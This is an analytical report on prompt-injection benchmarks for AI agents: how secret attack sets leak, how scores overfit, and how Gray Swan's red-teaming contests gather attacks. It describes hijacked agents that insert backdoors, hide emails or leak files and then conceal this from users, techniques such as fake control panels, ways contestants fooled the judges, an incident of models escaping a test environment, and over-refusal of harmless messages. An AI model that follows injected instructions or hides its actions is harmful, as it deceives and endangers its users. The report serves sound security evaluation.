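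A test set can also keep its attacks secret but make its scenarios public, as the Arena does for developers outside the partnership. These developers can practise on the scenarios and study the judges, which are also public. In 32 scenarios, an attack succeeds only if the agent performs the harmful action and its final reply also meets set criteria, which always include concealing what happened. An agent that obeyed the attacker and then told the user about it would therefore count as having resisted.

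A developer could lower its score by training the agent to confess. Users would be better off knowing, but a confession would not change the fact that the agent had inserted a backdoor into their code. This training would not lower the score in the seven scenarios where only the action counts.

Publishing the scenarios and judges has benefits that partly make up for this. Outsiders can run their own attacks against any model and look for this kind of gap in the scoring. If Gray Swan writes new scenarios for each round, as planned, developers will also have less time to practise on any one set of tasks.

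## How secret attacks leak into the systems they test

Leakage is any route by which a test's attacks influence the system tested and inflate its score. It can happen even when the custodian keeps every attack string off the public web. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists five routes for benchmarks in general. A model's training data may contain the test items themselves, the items' source documents, the outcome of an event that an item asks about, or many other items built on the same pattern. The system can also find the answers while the test is running. Withholding the items keeps them out of the training data but does not block the other four routes. Event outcomes matter for forecasting tests but hardly at all for attack sets. The rest apply to attack sets, which also have some routes of their own.

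### Publication and web crawling

The simplest way for secret attacks to leak is for someone to post them in a paper's appendix, a code repository or a blog. Web crawlers, which copy pages in bulk, collect the text, and a developer then trains a model on it. Developers can search their training data for a test's exact wording and delete any matches, but this misses reworded copies. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a fairly small model's score to the level of GPT-4's.

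An attack set can be secret even when its techniques are public. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts typed directly to a model to make it drop its safeguards. The attack set is secret, partly to reduce overfitting. But all the techniques came from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a developer can train against them without seeing the set.

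Some custodians mark their files with a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else. Developers can screen their training data for the code and discard any document that contains it, and a model that can reproduce the code was almost certainly trained on the files. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate between people, puts a canary in both its public and its private split. It claims to protect against contamination but not against every form of gaming, and only for entries that its developers can re-run.

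Canary codes work only if developers choose to filter for them, and a model that cannot reproduce a code may still have trained on the attacks it marks. The code is also lost when someone quotes an attack without it. This is harder to prevent with attack sets, because the custodian has to keep the code in the surrounding files. Putting it inside the attack string would change the attack and might reveal to the model that it is being tested.

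Nobody can reliably check afterwards whether a model trained on a given set. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested several detection methods on OLMo 2, an open model whose developers disclose that they trained it on one part of an arithmetic benchmark but not on another. None of the methods could robustly tell the two parts apart. Angulo and colleagues argue that for closed models the truthful answer is often "unknown".

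An agent with a web browser can also come across the attacks during the test, especially if part of the set is online, as the Arena's scenarios and 95 of its strings are. Custodians can cut the agent off from the internet and read its logs afterwards. They must do this for every run, because benchmark developers cannot know what access a later evaluator will allow. Cutting off the network can also fail. Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which models in a cyber-security test escaped their test environment and broke into another organisation's systems.

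### The developer's own servers

To test a closed model, the custodian has to send the attacks to the developer's servers, where the model reads them in tool outputs. By the end of the run, those servers have received every attack string in full, along with the task and tools around it.

The developer may store requests so that it can detect abuse or trace faults. A classifier that looks for injections may flag some of the stored text, and an engineer may add the flagged examples to the training data for the next filter. This can happen without anyone involved knowing that the text came from a test. A set that a custodian runs this way is therefore safest on its first run against each developer's models, since every later score depends on what the developer did with the earlier requests.

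There is evidence from another kind of test that developers do hold such data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the site, and one of its datasets consists of prompts that Cohere received through its own interface. The paper estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. It does not show that any company trained on the prompts that company had logged.

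Custodians can ask for a no-logging agreement, in which the developer promises either not to store the requests, or to delete them after a set time and not train on them. If the developer keeps its promise, the agreement prevents most leaks by this route. But outsiders cannot check that it does, and the agreement may make exceptions for suspected abuse, which an injection test closely resembles. The agreement also binds only the company that signs it, so if the judge is a language model from a second company, that company receives the attacks without being bound. Requests sent before the signing are not covered either.

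The custodian of an attack set can run open-weight models on its own machines, without sending the attacks to anyone else. This makes comparisons between open-weight and closed models uneven. By the tenth run of the same set, the developer of a closed model may have had nine chances to collect the attacks, while the developer of an open-weight model has had none.

### People who handle the attacks

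Organisations that keep attack sets secret sometimes share the attacks on purpose, as the Arena's organisers do with partner laboratories. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers safety teams "a continuous stream of adversarial findings" for designing filters and for training. It also advertises independent evaluations that a developer can cite in its model card. A customer who buys both may train a model on one batch of Gray Swan's findings and have it scored on another batch from the same competitions.

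Singh and colleagues trained models with different shares of Chatbot Arena data and scored them on a test set built from the same site. Increasing the share from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. The models were learning what voters like, so the size of the gain does not carry over to resisting attacks. But the result suggests that a developer can benefit from a custodian's data without having the exact test items.

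Leaks through staff and contractors are harder to trace. These people see the attacks when they write them, check the judge's verdicts or repair broken scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues designed the Arena's scenarios with OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, which all had models in the competition. Employees of those companies therefore knew at least some of the attackers' goals and entry points before any competitor did. The 464 participants also know the attack strings they wrote.

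Knowledge can pass from a custodian to a developer without anyone copying a file. A red teamer who changes jobs may remember that agents fall for fake control panels and write fifty training examples on that theme. Access lists and confidentiality terms discourage copying but cannot stop an engineer from using what they remember.

### Tuning on the score alone

Scores leak information about the attack set even if nobody at the developer reads the attacks. The developer submits a version of its agent, learns the attack success rate, changes something and submits again, keeping the changes that lower the rate. After enough rounds, some of those changes fit the quirks of this particular set.

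Luck alone can produce an apparent improvement. Suppose a hidden set has 500 attacks and the agent's true ASR, the rate it would show over an unlimited supply of similar attacks, is 5%. The standard error of a score is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 500), or about 1 point, so a score of 4% or 6% would be unremarkable. Suppose the developer then tests 20 variants with this same true ASR and publishes the lowest score. If their errors are independent, the lowest score will on average be about 1.87 standard errors below the true ASR, at about 3.2%. The developer appears to have cut successful attacks by more than a third, from 25 to 16, but the chosen variant would still score about 5% on 500 fresh attacks.

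In practice the errors are less independent than that, because the variants face the same attacks and are usually versions of one model. An attack that beats variant 3 will probably beat variant 4. If the results of any two variants on the same attack have a correlation of 0.8, the lowest of 20 scores averages about 4.2% instead of 3.2%. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, saw this in a real competition on the data-science site Kaggle. When they repeatedly split the hidden data, the top 50 entries mostly rose or fell together, which they attributed to related programs failing on roughly the same items. The variants still share an error that does not come from choosing among them. If the set happens to contain few attacks that work on this model, all 20 variants look too good.

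Similar attacks make the scores noisier. If the 500 strings are 50 templates with ten versions each, and all versions of a template succeed or fail together, the set contains only 50 independent trials. The standard error is then about 3 points. A developer that happens to block two or three templates would see a large fall in its ASR.

Feedback can do more damage than a single choice among finished variants. Blum and Hardt describe an attack on competitions in which entrants guess hidden yes-or-no labels. An entrant submits random guesses, keeps those that score better than half, and combines them by majority vote. In a simulation with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score, the combined entry scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

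An honest analyst can overfit to a hidden test set by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated data with coin-flip labels, so no method could truly exceed 50% accuracy. They picked the 500 features that best matched the labels, keeping only those that matched in both the training data and a hidden set of 10,000 examples. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the hidden set. An engineer who tries hundreds of small changes to an agent's instructions and keeps whatever lowers its score on the hidden attacks is doing much the same thing.

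### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to tell entrants less. Their rule, the Ladder, works as follows for an attack set:

1. The custodian chooses a step size, such as 1 point, and keeps a record of each developer's best published score.
2. It runs a new variant on the hidden set.
3. If the variant's ASR is lower than the best score by more than one step, the custodian publishes it, rounded to the nearest step, and it becomes the new best.
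4. Otherwise the custodian repeats the old best score.

With 500 attacks and a 1-point step, five submissions might go like this:

| Variant | Successful attacks | ASR on the hidden set | What the developer is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 5.2% | 5% |
| 2 | 23 | 4.6% | 5% |
| 3 | 19 | 3.8% | 4% |
| 4 | 17 | 3.4% | 4% |
| 5 | 24 | 4.8% | 4% |

The developer cannot tell from the last two answers that variant 4 did better than variant 5, so it cannot accumulate small lucky gains. A large lucky gain still gets through, as the 3.2% from the example above would pass a 1-point step and be reported as 3%.

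Blum and Hardt also give a version that doesn't require choosing a step size. It compares the new variant with the best one on each attack and requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference. They call this test a heuristic, and it relies on a normal approximation that is less accurate when the attack success rate is close to zero, as it is for the most resistant agents.

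Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, called Thresholdout, needs a practice set as well as a hidden one:

1. The custodian sets a tolerance and a budget, which is the number of times it will correct the developer.
2. The developer submits a variant, and the custodian scores it on both sets.
3. If the two scores differ by less than the tolerance, with a little random noise added, the custodian returns the practice score. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
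4. If they differ by more, the custodian returns the hidden score with noise added and takes one off the budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the custodian stops answering.

A developer that does not overfit can ask an enormous number of questions, because agreement between its own results and those on the hidden set reveals almost nothing about that set. Only disagreements use up the budget, which under the theory can grow no faster than roughly the square of the hidden set's size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) cites this limit as a drawback of the method.

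Both rules assume that the hidden items are independent draws from one fixed population. Attack strings are not independent, since competitors copy one another's templates and organisers pick the attacks that worked. The population also shifts as attackers change their methods. At best, the rules protect the estimate for attacks like those in the set. The Ladder also assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the hidden set has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

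The guarantees also require large attack sets. For 20 submissions, 95% confidence and an error of at most 10 points, Blum and Hardt's bound requires about 30,000 attacks. Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires more than a million, even with a budget of one correction. These are worst-case guarantees, and both teams got good results in their experiments with far less data. Dwork and colleagues used a tolerance of 4 points in their experiments, which does little harm when accuracy is near 50%, but with that tolerance an agent with a true ASR of 5% could be reported as having 1%.

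The assumption that fits attack sets worst is that only the correct labels need to be secret. This holds in a Kaggle competition, where everyone has the test inputs. In an injection test, everyone knows the correct response, which is to ignore the hidden instruction, and the custodian has to protect the input. The Ladder and Thresholdout only restrict what a developer learns from scores, so they don't help if the developer's servers have stored the attacks.

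Simpler limits are more common. Kaggle limits how often entrants can submit and rounds their scores, but it rounded to five decimal places, which is too fine to stop the majority-vote attack. Blum and Hardt show that this attack works whenever scores are accurate to within 1/√n, where n is the number of hidden items. For 500 attacks that is 4.5 points, so rounding an ASR to one decimal place gives no protection. A cap on submissions does limit the damage if the custodian counts by company, not by account. Singh and colleagues recommend a public cap, for example three variants at a time per company, and permanent publication of every score, including those of private variants. Readers who saw all 20 scores could tell that 3.2% was the luckiest of a group centred on 5%.

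### How much leakage has mattered

The older evidence comes from private versions of public knowledge and reasoning tests. *NitiBench+* (2026) cites GSM1k, a private counterpart to a public set of school arithmetic problems. Several model families did up to 13% worse on the private set. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes private versions of a question-answering benchmark that had to pass four statistical checks of similarity before use. Among 20 models, some still scored as much as 16 points higher on the public version. Such a gap can mean that a model has seen the public questions, that the private ones are harder, or both.

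Competition leaderboards have a more mixed record. In the Kaggle contest that Blum and Hardt analysed, 200 teams made 1,785 scorable submissions, and the public and final scores agreed within the expected noise. Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts who check only whether a new entry clearly beats their last one are in effect following the Ladder. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026), by a competitor in a medical-imaging contest, reports that choices with large effects on the public score, which was calculated from 103 images, held up on the private data, while choices with small effects did not.

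Chatbot Arena let some companies test model variants privately without publishing every score, so a company could publish only its best. Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. Companies could select their best score without seeing any secret test text, because the site has none.

Fewer studies compare public and new prompts in safety and agent tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models, which are classifiers that screen prompts for harmful requests. Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of newly written ones, while the model with the smallest gap scored 6.5 points lower on the new prompts. Young suggests that training on public benchmarks may explain this. But there were only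 145 new prompts, and most of them disguised the request as research or business, while many of the public ones were blunter. Young had predicted that guardrails would catch sophisticated attacks less often, and that weakness could produce the same gap without any leakage.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports that Protect AI's injection detector made no errors on a test that overlapped with public data, and takes this as evidence of memorisation. For a fair comparison, it uses 200 prompts from the public benchmark JailbreakBench, which it describes as unseen by every classifier. Young listed the same benchmark among the public collections that guardrails may have trained on. Both descriptions could be right, since the studies tested different sets of models, but the fairness of *GuardNet*'s comparison depends on a claim about training data that readers cannot check.

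The closest comparison for agents is *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well agents use tools and divides its tasks into 500 public and 500 private ones. The gap between public and private scores ranged from −0.8 points for Kimi K2.5 to +9.6 for one of OpenAI's models, and averaged +8.4 for OpenAI's models and +4.8 for Anthropic's. *MCP-Atlas* describes these gaps as an audit signal, not evidence of contamination, which seems right. With 500 tasks in each half and a pass rate near 50%, chance alone could make one half several points easier. But that would shift all the models by similar amounts, so the differences between developers are more suspicious than the average gap. Those differences could still arise because one company's models happen to be good at the kinds of task in the public half.

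*GIM* (2026), a test of general reasoning, found no such gap between public and private scores, which had a correlation of about 0.97 across 47 model configurations. If the public half was too new for any model to have trained on it, this result is a baseline and gives little evidence about whether a gap would appear in later years.

The design of *NitiBench+*, which covers Thai law, could separate exposure from difficulty. *NitiBench+* ran 13 models on the full set and checked that the public part, the secret test and the whole gave similar scores. If a later model does much better on the public part than on the secret one, difficulty is an unlikely reason. The benchmark also keeps 672 questions in reserve in case the secret test leaks. An attack-set custodian could make the same check by scoring both halves before publishing one. None of these comparisons covers instructions hidden in content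 that an agent reads, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

### Blocking a string or closing a weakness

Memorising a leaked attack has some value outside the test, unlike memorising the answer to an arithmetic problem, because a system that blocks the leaked string is also safe from a criminal who copies it. Developers should train on the attacks they know about, and the only drawback is that the test score becomes misleading. Whether custodians should tell developers about working attacks is a separate question.

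In the example above, 25 of 500 attacks succeed. If the developer obtains those 25 strings and adds a filter for their exact text, the agent's ASR on the set falls from 5% to 0%. An attacker who changes a few words gets past the filter, and on 500 new attacks of the same kind the ASR is 5% again. If the developer instead limits the tools that the agent may call, as Progent does, rewording an attack helps the attacker much less. Both defenses could get the same score on the leaked set.

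Training usually falls between the two, as it did for MetaSecAlign, which resisted the public template far better than it resisted new attacks found through a long search. For tests in general, Angulo and colleagues suggest that the evaluator fix a list of changes that should not matter, such as new names or numbers, before scoring, and then report results on both the original and the altered items. If rewording attacks in ways that should not matter raised ASR sharply, that would suggest the system had learned the original strings.

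Maple and colleagues warn that a system can also learn what attacks look like and refuse anything similar, harmless or not. Across the eight open-weight models they tested, the average rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain harmful requests to 18.65% for the same requests wrapped in jailbreaks. But three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses with the jailbreaks than without them. Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons, including real robustness, errors by their judges, and models that reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. An agent that rejects messages this way might ignore a coworker's email because it contains a list of instructions. To catch this, a test needs ordinary messages that resemble attacks, and the custodian has to keep them as secret as the attacks.

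## Collecting new attacks through human competitions

An attack set becomes less useful as a test as it leaks, so its custodian needs a supply of new attacks. One way to get them is a red-teaming competition, in which the organiser puts AI agents online in simulated settings, offers prizes for hijacking them, and keeps the attack strings that worked. CAISI backs these competitions because contestants, like real attackers, keep looking for new methods and fit them to particular targets.

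Gray Swan ran the two contests behind the benchmarks discussed so far. The Agent Red Teaming (ART) challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena lasted three weeks, and a paper on it appeared in March 2026. Gray Swan also calls its whole competition platform Arena, and that platform had hosted 19 challenges by December 2026.

### From scenarios to a benchmark

The organisers begin by writing scenarios. The Arena had 18 for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a screen. For each, the organisers wrote most of a conversation, ending with a tool's output that had a blank for the contestant's text. The agent then had one turn to respond, in which it could make several tool calls. The harmful action was always close to the user's task. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check urgent emails, and the attacker wants it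 to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Contestants do not know which model they are attacking. This discourages them from spending all their time on a famous model or one known to be weak, and it lets companies enter models they have not released. ART gave each model one code name. The Arena gave every contestant a different random set of names and preselected the model whose name came first alphabetically. Most of its models had between 130 and 160 different attackers, but the number of attempts varied. For example, contestants made about 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5 and about 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven of the 22 models in ART remain unnamed at their developers' request.

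The organisers release scenarios in waves. ART had four weekly waves, and the Arena had a pilot with four scenarios, then two main waves with 37. Waves give contestants something new to do once they have solved the first scenarios, but they also mean that a model added late faces attackers with weeks of practice. OpenAI's o3 joined ART near the end, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated its attack success rate (ASR).

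### Judging

The Arena used two judges. The tool judge is a program that compares the agent's tool calls, shell commands or clicks with the action the attacker wanted. The prompt judge is a language model that scores the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, and an attack must score above 7 on each. One criterion is always concealment, meaning that the reply must not reveal the hidden instruction or the harmful action. In some scenarios the agent must also give the user a false reason for what it did. Dziemian and colleagues added the concealment rule because users tend to read only the final reply, and few would search a long log of tool calls for signs of an attack.

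The prompt judge receives the conversation without the attacker's text. This makes it harder for an attack to hijack the judge as well as the agent.

The concealment rule has a large effect on the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and also satisfied the prompt judge in about 53% of those cases, which gives its published ASR of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 satisfied the prompt judge in only 23.7% of such cases, so its published ASR of 0.5% implies harmful actions in about 2% of attempts. Gemini's published ASR was 17 times Claude's, but it performed the harmful action only about eight times as often. Users whose agent has sent a confidential file to a stranger will care more about that action than about the wording of the reply.

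ART judged submissions with programs, a majority vote of three language models, or both. A contestant who disagreed with a rejection could appeal a limited number of times a day, first to a stronger reasoning model and then to a person at the UK AI Security Institute. Contestants had no reason to appeal a success, so appeals did not catch wrongly accepted attacks. In one scenario the agent was not allowed to write French, and a contestant got past the judge by having the agent repeat "week-end", a word that French borrowed from English. In another, the attack was supposed to make the agent knowingly overcharge for insulin, but a contestant convinced the agent that the product was ten times as strong as usual, so the price looked fair.

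To remove cases like these, the ART team checked the successful attacks with a stricter judge, which was told to give a low score when unsure, and then kept up to five attacks for each pair of scenario and model. The benchmark has 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840 (44 scenarios × 22 models × 5 attacks), so nearly every pair must have reached its limit. The Arena's team kept up to nine per pair and ended with 2,679, partly because the most resistant models had few successful attacks to sample. The set includes 44 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 344 that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

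### What the contests found

The table also includes the Hazard Hunt, which Gray Swan held on its platform from 16 to 27 November 2026. The figures for the contest come from the front page of Gray Swan's hazard tracker, where they appear beside it. The page gives the number of tested models as 26 in one place and 24 in another.

| | ART, 2025 | Arena, paper of March 2026 | Hazard Hunt, November 2026 |
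|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 | 4,508 |
| Models | 22 | 13 | 26 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million chats | 271,588 chats, without duplicates | 5.7 million messages |
| Successful attacks | About 62,000 | 8,648 | 157,308 |
| Overall ASR per attempt | 3.5% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| Lowest and highest ASR for a model | 1.47% and 6.49% | 0.5% and 8.5% | 0.3% and 11.4% |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 | Not listed |
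| Attacks kept for the benchmark | 4,700 | 2,679 | Not listed |

The three overall rates are close, but this does not show that agents stopped improving, because the competitions used different models and attacks. ART mixed hidden instructions with attacks typed directly to the agent, while the Arena had only hidden instructions. The competitions also count attempts differently. The Hazard Hunt's rate would probably be higher if Gray Swan counted it per chat, since a chat can contain several messages.

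The overall attack success rate in ART depends on whether successes are divided by chats or by user sessions. Gray Swan (2025) used chats in its summary of the results and reported 3.5%, while the paper's figure, based on sessions, is 12.7%. The paper also reports that indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%, which supports the choice of indirect injection for the next contest.

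The Arena's rate also depends on which attacks the contestants chose to submit. Contestants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 of the 271,588 attempts, about a quarter, and 12.8% of the submissions succeeded. An unsubmitted attempt counted as a failure even if it worked.

Claude Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of only 0.5%, but contestants attacked it successfully in 13 of the 37 main scenarios. They succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of attacks that worked.

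These figures describe models with less protection than many products have. The organisers asked vendors to switch off any default filters, and they disabled extended reasoning on all but three models to keep the comparison fair to models without it. Reasoning probably affects the results, since Kimi K2 resisted the benchmark's attacks somewhat better with it.

### What an attack costs

Dividing the prize pool by the number of successful attacks gives about $2.80 per success in ART and $4.60 in the Arena. But each attack in the finished benchmark cost more in ART, about $37 in prizes for each of its 4,700 attacks compared with about $15 for each of the Arena's 2,679, because ART's organisers kept only one success in 13.

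The average cost of a successful attack hides large differences between targets. The Arena paid about 15 cents in prizes per attempt. If the prize pool is spread evenly over attempts, a success against Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than $2 and one against Claude Opus 4.5 about $30. Developers would learn the most about a resistant model from the attacks that succeed against it, but these are expensive to collect and will become more so as models improve.

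Prizes are also only part of the bill. The main items they leave out are:

- **Model calls.** A single AgentDojo scenario on GPT-4o cost about 5.6 cents in 2024. At that price, ART's 1.8 million chats would have cost about $100,000. The true figure could be very different, since some chats were long and sponsors may have supplied their models free.
- **Judging.** ART paid for up to three language-model verdicts on each submission, more for appeals, and staff time at the UK AI Security Institute.
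- **Scenarios and staff.** The Arena paper has 31 authors from six organisations.
- **Containment.** According to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Gray Swan and outside testers look for ways an agent could escape from the simulated environments, and the company monitors the agents during contests.
- **Unpaid work.** Only 161 of ART's almost 2,000 contestants won anything, and the top ten took $53,700, or 31% of the pool.

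Besides building a benchmark from the attacks, Gray Swan uses contest data to train two of its products, an automated attacker called Shade and a filter called Cygnal, according to *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a profile on Forbes' Bosnian site. A public institute that ran the same contest only to measure security would have to justify the whole cost by the measurement.

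### Who takes part

Human competitions collect most of their attacks from fewer people than the headline numbers suggest. Gray Swan's marketing page, *Test Safety at Scale*, advertises the perspectives of more than 23,000 people. In the Hazard Hunt, 1,179 of 4,508 contestants had at least one success. In the Arena, the 50 most active of the 464 contestants accounted for about 88% each of the attempts, submissions and successes, so a benchmark built from such a contest mostly reflects the habits of a few dozen people.

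Those few dozen come from varied backgrounds. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. The Forbes profile describes a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company who began attacking models for fun and entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year. The engineer earned $10,000, less than $10 per challenge, so money can't be the whole motive. Contestants also gain a reputation and sometimes a job. ART's ten best attackers won fast-tracked interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute.

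Fredrikson also said that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. Fooling a chatbot took persistence and skill with language, whereas attacking an agent can mean setting up a test environment and planting text where the agent will find it. Gray Swan now runs beginners' challenges between its large contests, and it releases new challenges every Wednesday in its *Proving Ground*, some of them on indirect injection. For some private contests that involve unreleased safeguards or no safeguards, it uses vetted contestants who sign non-disclosure agreements.

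### What the prizes reward

Contestants look for the attacks that the rules reward. ART's main ranking counted unique successes, and the five leaders tied on 924, so the organisers ranked them by speed. Since 924 is 21 times 44, they had probably succeeded in nearly every scenario against nearly every model. The quickest way to reach such a total is to adapt one widely effective approach, so the results contain many variations on the same idea. One Arena contestant did this with the fake control panel that worked in 21 scenarios.

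Some other ART prizes went to the first person to beat a particular model in a particular scenario, which rewarded trying the hard cases early. Gray Swan also set aside $5,000 for the first 50 newcomers to succeed and $10,000 for over-refusals, where the agent wrongly turned down a harmless request, according to its rules page, *Agent Red Teaming*. The contestant in fourth place won the largest total, $9,262. None of the ART prizes that Gray Swan lists rewarded an attack for using a new technique, although *Test Safety at Scale* claims that contestants have an incentive to find what is new.

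Other organisers have rewarded efficiency. Nasr and colleagues took points off for long attack strings. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a contest in which teams tried to extract secrets from chatbots, and the best attack was the one that extracted the most secrets in the fewest attempts. Penalising failures puts contestants closer to the position of a criminal who risks detection with each one, but it probably also yields fewer attacks, because contestants will try fewer unusual ideas.

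### Whether contestants resemble real attackers

Arena contestants had information that an outsider usually lacks. They knew the exact tool call they had to cause, and they could see the whole conversation up to the point of attack and which tools the agent had already used. They could also retry without penalty. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their attack success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn.

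That description is right about the attacker's information but not about skill. The published ASR averages over every attempt, including those by beginners and those experts expected to fail. A skilled attacker with the same information would do better than the average. Real attackers can also choose their goals, whereas the Arena's organisers assigned goals to participants. An attacker who finds that an agent will not move money can try to steal a password instead.

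The realism of the scenarios may also affect the ASR, which was 4.82% in tool-use scenarios, 3.13% in screen scenarios and 2.51% in coding scenarios. The organisers built the coding scenarios from real repositories and transcripts of real coding tools, and they suggest the models resisted better because these scenarios looked more like the models' safety training. If so, the other scenarios overstate the danger. But the coding scenarios also had different harmful actions, which may have been harder to bring about, and the results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

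### Other contests and later editions

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject, a contest on attacking an email assistant, took a more open approach. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2024) told entrants which kinds of defence they would face, including Spotlighting and a classifier called PromptShield. The organisers later published the contest's code and a dataset from the contest, described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which some prize-winning contestants co-wrote. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025), one aim of the contest was to teach people about indirect injection, and openness suited that aim. However, any developer can train on the published attacks, so they are a poor test of models built since.

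Dziemian and colleagues also mention b3, a 2026 benchmark that uses large-scale crowdsourcing to test the language models inside agents. Security companies have also begun to hold contests. Mitchell (2026), in *CrowdStrike launches AI security challenge with AWS*, reports an August 2026 contest on attacks against agents, with $100,000 in prizes.

There is good evidence that the Arena's benchmark has had new editions, but not that they came out quarterly, as its organisers had planned. The test that TechFeed described for Claude Opus 5 already differed from the one in the paper. In October, Gray Swan opened a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI and new scenarios each week until 2 November. The tracker's early December entry for version 2.0 of the benchmark does not link it to a particular contest.

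Gray Swan has run 19 challenges since September 2024, about one every six weeks, so it could probably hold a contest every quarter. But those challenges also covered chatbots, images and models' reasoning, and a new edition of an injection benchmark needs new injection scenarios, judges and enough contestants who can still beat the latest models. The prize pool for Indirect Prompt Injection Black was seven and a half times the Arena's, which suggests that attracting enough of these contestants is becoming more expensive.

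## Bias from choosing attacks that broke a particular model

The Arena's benchmark contains 2,679 attacks, about 1% of the contestants' attempts, and each had succeeded against some model at least once. A score on such a set does not estimate how often attacks in general succeed. The attack success rate (ASR) against Gemini 2.5 Pro was 8.5% in the contest and 45% on the benchmark, and the ASR against Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.5% in the contest and 2.5% on the benchmark.

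The higher numbers do harm because the selection doesn't raise every model's score equally. It puts the source models at a disadvantage, because each faces attacks that organisers kept for having beaten it. Models released later look better by comparison because no attacks were chosen for having beaten them. The selection also hides any technique that would work only on a new model, because an attack that failed against every contest model never entered the set.

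### A worked example

Suppose a contest collects 100 attacks that broke model A, 100 that broke model B and 100 that broke model C. When rerun, an attack succeeds 60% of the time on the model it originally broke and 20% of the time on any other model. Model D comes out after the contest and is as robust as the others.

| Attacks collected from | Successes on A | Successes on D |
|---|---|---|
| A (100 attacks) | 60 | 20 |
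| B (100 attacks) | 20 | 20 |
| C (100 attacks) | 20 | 20 |
| All 300 | 100 (33%) | 60 (20%) |
| The 200 from B and C | 40 (20%) | 40 (20%) |

D's developer could truthfully advertise a score 13 points lower than A's, though the two models are equally robust. Leaving out the attacks chosen because they broke A removes the difference. The bias equals the share of the set chosen for breaking the model, multiplied by the gap between the rerun rate and the transfer rate. Here that is one third of 40 points, or about 13. The bias is small if few of the attacks were chosen this way, or if attacks work about as well on other models as on their source.

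Excluding attacks does not reveal D's own weaknesses. If contestants also attacked D and found 100 attacks that behaved like the others, all four models would score 30% on the full set of 400.

The Arena provides weak evidence that some attacks suit particular models. Text that imitates an agent's reasoning was the most successful strategy among contest attempts. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the benchmark on every model, this strategy succeeded 27% of the time, slightly behind three others at around 30%. They suggest that models may format their reasoning differently. If so, an imitation that fits a future model's format would probably have failed in the contest, so the benchmark would not contain it.

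### Why a recorded success can fail on a rerun

Because a model's responses vary, one recorded success is weak evidence of how often an attack string works. Attacks that have all worked before can therefore succeed in only 60% of reruns.

Suppose contestants try 1,020 strings on a model, of which 1,000 are weak, with a 1% chance of success each, and 20 are strong, with a 50% chance. On average, ten weak and ten strong strings succeed. A success therefore raises the chance that a string is strong from about 2% to 50%, but half the successful strings are still weak. If the organisers rerun the 20 successful strings, they can expect about five successes from the strong ones and almost none from the weak ones, a success rate of about 26%.

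A second success would be much better evidence that a string is strong. About 98% of the five or so strings that succeed twice are strong. But requiring it means the organisers also discard half of the strong strings that had succeeded once.

Randomness in the judge can also produce chance successes. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested jailbreaks on five open-weight models. When a jailbreak had to pass ten independent evaluations instead of one, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by 12 to 24 points in all 11 configurations. The drop disappeared when they turned off the randomness in the judge, so they attribute all of it to the judge. Admitting only jailbreaks that had already passed ten times raised the later ten-pass ASR by 12 to 30 points. Some of these tests used only ten prompts, so one changed verdict could move a rate by ten points, but the direction was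 consistent.

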